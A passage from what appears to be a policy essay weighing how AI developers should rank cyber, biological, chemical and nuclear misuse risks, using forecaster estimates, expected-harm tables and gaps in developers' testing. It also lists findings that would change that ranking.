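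However, a patch helps only if people install it, as WannaCry showed. No one has measured how well AI defences work against ordinary crimes such as phishing. Anterola and colleagues consider these defences mature, but say this is their own judgement.

Biological defence is slowest at the beginning of an outbreak. Regulators authorised the first widely used COVID-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and by then the disease had killed well over a million people. Cyber defenders can often release a patch within days. The third premise is therefore true at present, but it depends on how well countries have prepared. Stocks of protective masks, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccine production would all reduce a pathogen's advantage.

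### Rare outbreaks and everyday crime

Another objection is that cybercrime is harming people now, while AI-assisted biological attacks are hypothetical. Those who put biology first reply that AI developers may be able to do little to prevent cybercrime, however large its measured harm. Banks, insurers and police already have strong reasons to fight fraud, and criminals who can't use one model can often use another. These points weaken the case for putting cyber first, but the point about switching models also applies to biology once anyone can download a capable model.

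The more serious worry is that the worst biological outcomes may be too improbable to justify much effort. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After 65 of the forecasters learned the results of the laboratory trial, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%.

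The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. That result would raise their median forecast from 0.3% to 0.7%. They expected a fivefold improvement in laboratory success to only about double the risk, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill.

These answers allow a rough comparison with cyber risk. The table uses a value of $14.2 million per expected death. The last two columns assume that outbreak sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 0.7, starting at 100,000 deaths.

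| Rise in yearly chance of an outbreak | Every outbreak kills 100,000 | No outbreak kills more than 100 million | No outbreak kills more than 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | $0.14 billion | $2.3 billion | $9.5 billion |
| 0.1 percentage points | $1.4 billion | $23 billion | $95 billion |
| 0.4 percentage points | $5.7 billion | $93 billion | $379 billion |

Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in cyber harm. The biological figure is higher than this in three of the nine cases. The bottom row matches the forecasters' answer about a fivefold improvement. If a trial found an improvement that large, biological risk would therefore come first unless nearly all outbreaks stayed close to the minimum size. But no trial has found one, and the forecasters may have raised their estimates partly because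 such a result would suggest that AI had become more dangerous in other ways.

This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the worst outcome alone, because moving from the first column to the last multiplies the harm by 67 without any change in what AI does. A defender of putting biology first can reasonably reply that society should spend extra to avoid a catastrophe it couldn't absorb. That justifies giving biology some additional weight, but the defender still has to show that AI raises the probability of such a catastrophe.

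### Chemical risk

Developers usually put chemical and biological weapons in one category. The two share some safeguards, such as refusals and monitoring, but biological weapons could kill far more people. The outbreaks in the table's middle column kill 1.6 million people on average. A chemical attack that kills 1,000 people would have to be about 1,600 times as likely as one of these outbreaks to cause the same expected number of deaths.

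By the standard of past attacks, however, chemical risk looks worse. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin killed 13 people in Tokyo, more than twice as many as the anthrax letters. Poisoning also leaves less time to treat victims than infection does. An attack on the scale of Tokyo's could cross the casualty threshold in California's SB 53, so a developer can't ignore chemical weapons just because biological ones could be worse.

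The shared category creates a gap in testing. OpenAI uses biological tests as indicators of both biological and chemical risk, and all eight of its current tests for Astra are about biology. A model that was much better at chemistry than at biology could score poorly on them and still give dangerous help with a chemical weapon. Chemical risk probably deserves less effort than contagious disease, but it needs its own tests.

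### Nuclear risk

If developers prioritized risks by their worst outcomes, nuclear weapons would be near the top of their lists. The bomb in the Long Beach scenario would do about $1.9 trillion of harm, equivalent to about 134,000 deaths, and a nuclear war could be thousands of times worse. Yet OpenAI gives nuclear risk lower priority than biology because the necessary knowledge is classified and fissile material is hard to get. OpenAI also says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

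Scarce fissile material makes a nuclear attack less likely but no less severe, so developers already let likelihood override severity. To be consistent, they should also count the practical difficulty of laboratory work when they rank biological risk. The best reply is that AI might eventually teach someone laboratory skills but can't supply enriched uranium. This reply applies to terrorists who want to build a bomb, but not to hackers who interfere with weapons that states already have.

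The difficulty of testing is a weaker reason, because a company's failure to measure a danger is no evidence that the danger is small. When a company can't measure a danger, government scientists with access to classified information should probably do the testing. OpenAI says it will work with national security officials on how to assess nuclear and radiological risks.

### Findings that would change the order

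The present evidence justifies strict biological safeguards, even without proof that AI helps novices in the laboratory, because one attack with a contagious pathogen could do more harm than many years of cybercrime. But it doesn't justify treating cyber risk as secondary, because Astra already meets OpenAI's highest cyber threshold but fell short on every current test for the highest biological one.

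A new laboratory trial could shift this balance more than any other single study. If current models raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%, a trial as large as the one in 2025 would very probably detect it, and the case for putting biology first would be much stronger. But detecting a rise from 5% to only 10% with reasonable confidence would take roughly 700 participants. After seeing the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. A trial with trained biologists would be at least as useful, since they are closer to being able to cause the worst outcomes.

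If a large trial found no benefit from AI for novices or trained biologists, developers could reasonably relax some restrictions on biological research and move staff to cyber. They should also move staff to cyber if AI-assisted attackers repeatedly exploited new flaws faster than hospitals and power companies could install patches, or if a cyberattack killed thousands of people. Evidence that AI was cutting total cybercrime losses would instead support putting biology first.

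Chemical risk would move up in priority if separate tests showed that models gave novices much more practical help with chemistry than with biology. For nuclear risk, the most important finding would be that AI made it substantially easier to produce or steal fissile material. The public might never learn of such a finding, because the tests would be classified.
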